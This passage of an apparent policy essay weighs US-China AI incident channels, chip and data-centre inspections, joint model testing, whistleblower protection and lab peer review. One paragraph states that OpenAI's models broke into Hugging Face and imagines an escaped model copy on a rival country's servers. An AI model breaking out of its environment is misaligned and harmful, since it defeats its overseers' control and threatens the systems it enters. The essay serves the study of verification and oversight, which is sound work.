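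Crisis communication between the United States and China has failed before. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. They quote Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who recommends named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. Regular practice would also help. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have run centres that exchange routine arms control notices, so staff on each side know the line works before a crisis.

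The victim of a break-in can speed up disclosure by reporting it directly, as Hugging Face could after OpenAI's models broke in. If an escaped copy of a model were on servers in a rival country, that country's government might find it first and suspect an attack. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by AI Safety in China warns of this misreading. A channel between the two governments would then be most useful for explaining that the break-in was an accident, but the explanation would need evidence. During a crisis, a rival government would probably be less willing to believe such an explanation than the foreign experts who accepted the first Soviet account of Chernobyl.

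### Are China's promises worth anything?

Sceptics argue that a Chinese promise is worthless because nobody inside China can expose a breach. Leaders might sign in bad faith, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, or sign in good faith and never learn that a company had broken the agreement. An American breach would be more likely to be reported in the press, so an unverified deal would constrain the United States more than China. Mistrust is already high. In September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models, probably with their government's knowledge, and China called the charge groundless.

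This is a good argument against relying on pledges, and the Wuhan outbreak supports it, but it is much weaker against agreements that inspectors can check. The asymmetry is also smaller in military programmes, where democracies have kept secrets for decades. If a classified American model escaped from a military laboratory, the public would not necessarily learn of it any sooner than if a Chinese one did.

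Others think China could be a workable partner because it has its own reasons to fear an accident. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Sun makes a similar point about the alert system, which requires the two sides to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities but not to trust each other first. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, host Jordan Schneider expects Chinese labs to build models capable of cheap and powerful cyberattacks soon, and criminals could use those models against China as easily as against anyone else. Su adds that Beijing's central control over infrastructure and companies might help it respond to an AI disaster better than Washington could.

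The Chinese railways' record since the Wenzhou crash supports Su's point, but central power helps only once the central government knows about a problem. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment cautions in The News International that neither government seems ready for a real loss of control. Both countries want to avoid a disaster, but neither is eager to admit that it nearly caused one.

A third group points to problems in Washington. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who understand the models lack power and those with power can't evaluate them. CAISI, the US testing centre, relies on voluntary arrangements with companies. The White House removed its new director after four days in April 2026, and officials reportedly told it in June to pause publication of its evaluations. An executive order that month encouraged developers to give the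 government up to 30 days' access before release, but did not require it. Companies are also left out of the incident channel, although they would be the first to know of most incidents.

Ideology also limits agreement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Given what happened to the Geneva talks, a Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder whether an American promise would bind the companies or survive the next election.

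Fragmented oversight in the United States probably delays warnings as much as Chinese secrecy does. It is less of an obstacle to learning the truth later, because American states, courts and reporters can act without the president's consent. Congress could also fix much of the fragmentation with a single law requiring companies to report to one federal office. China could pass such a law too, but it would still lack independent outsiders to check whether officials obeyed it.

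Sheehan expects the most important steps for now to be domestic, and has low expectations of a hotline or a grand bargain. He would rather see the two governments exchange methods for testing models. In the ChinaTalk interview, he says that Chinese labs' tests for the most severe risks are far behind American ones, partly because Chinese companies spend so much effort complying with other rules. An exchange that improved those tests would help with the first step, noticing, even if Beijing never reported an incident.

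### Designs that need less candour

Negotiators can choose what to check, and the choice determines how many people have to be honest.

| Design | Who must be candid | What it could find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre checks | Hardly anyone, if inspectors have access | Large undeclared sites | Dangerous behaviour in a declared one |
| Joint testing | The lab, in handing over the real model | Dangerous abilities | Models the lab keeps back |
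| Protection for informants | One employee | Faults that managers hide | Anything nobody dares to report |
| Confidential peer review | Managers and many of their staff | Near misses and bad habits | Whatever the hosts conceal together |

Chip checks resemble the INF inspections. Satellites can see a large data centre and its cooling equipment, and its electricity supply limits what it can run. If each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, a site that draws 150 megawatts can run about

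150,000 / 1.5 = 100,000 chips

Inspectors could compare a count of a country's AI chips with the number it declared and with manufacturers' sales records. They would learn how much computing power the country had, which they would need to know to verify a limit on training, but not whether a model had tried to escape.

Foreign suppliers' sales records will become less useful if China makes more of its own chips. According to Fudan University, Chinese products already made up more than 41 per cent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025. Chinese officials worry that American chips might contain back doors. They would see a device that reported a chip's location to a foreign inspector as a back door, unless engineers from both countries had designed and examined it.

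Joint testing examines the model itself. A lab could submit a weaker version than the one it uses. To detect this, testers can compute a short digital fingerprint of the submitted model's file, which changes if anyone alters the file, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. This would reveal a substitution, but not a stronger model that the lab never mentioned. Many Chinese models are easier to verify in this way than the leading American ones because their weights are open.

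Sheehan points out that learning to test for a dangerous ability can also help a lab build it, so the two sides would probably have to begin with general methods rather than detailed questions about weapons. They could also run the same tests separately and exchange results, which would protect their secrets but again leave each side relying on the other's word.

Informants could reveal what tests miss. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime atomic bomb project, argued in the 1990s that a disarmament treaty should give citizens the right and duty to report violations to an international body. A Chinese AI engineer who reported to foreigners could be charged with espionage, and an American with a security clearance would also risk prison. A more realistic agreement would require each country to protect people who report to a domestic office, and require that office to forward serious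 incidents through the channel within a fixed time, without names. The agreement would still depend on how well the office did its job, but the company's managers would no longer be able to block a report.

Peer review between labs may be the easiest measure to start because it doesn't require a treaty, though it requires the most candour. Thorbecke sees companies' self-interest as more promising than an agreement between leaders, and some Chinese companies have begun to involve outsiders. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests for severe risks, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has called for international cooperation on AI that improves itself. Visiting engineers could begin by reviewing how a lab handled its near misses, without seeing the model's weights.

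Nuclear operators accept review visits partly because an accident at one plant hurts them all. After Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power and the country closed its reactors, although none was an RBMK, the type used at Chernobyl. An AI company may gain customers from a rival's accident, and it has more reason to suspect visitors of stealing its methods. Labs would probably need an outside incentive to be frank, such as higher insurance premiums or fewer orders from large customers if they refused a review.
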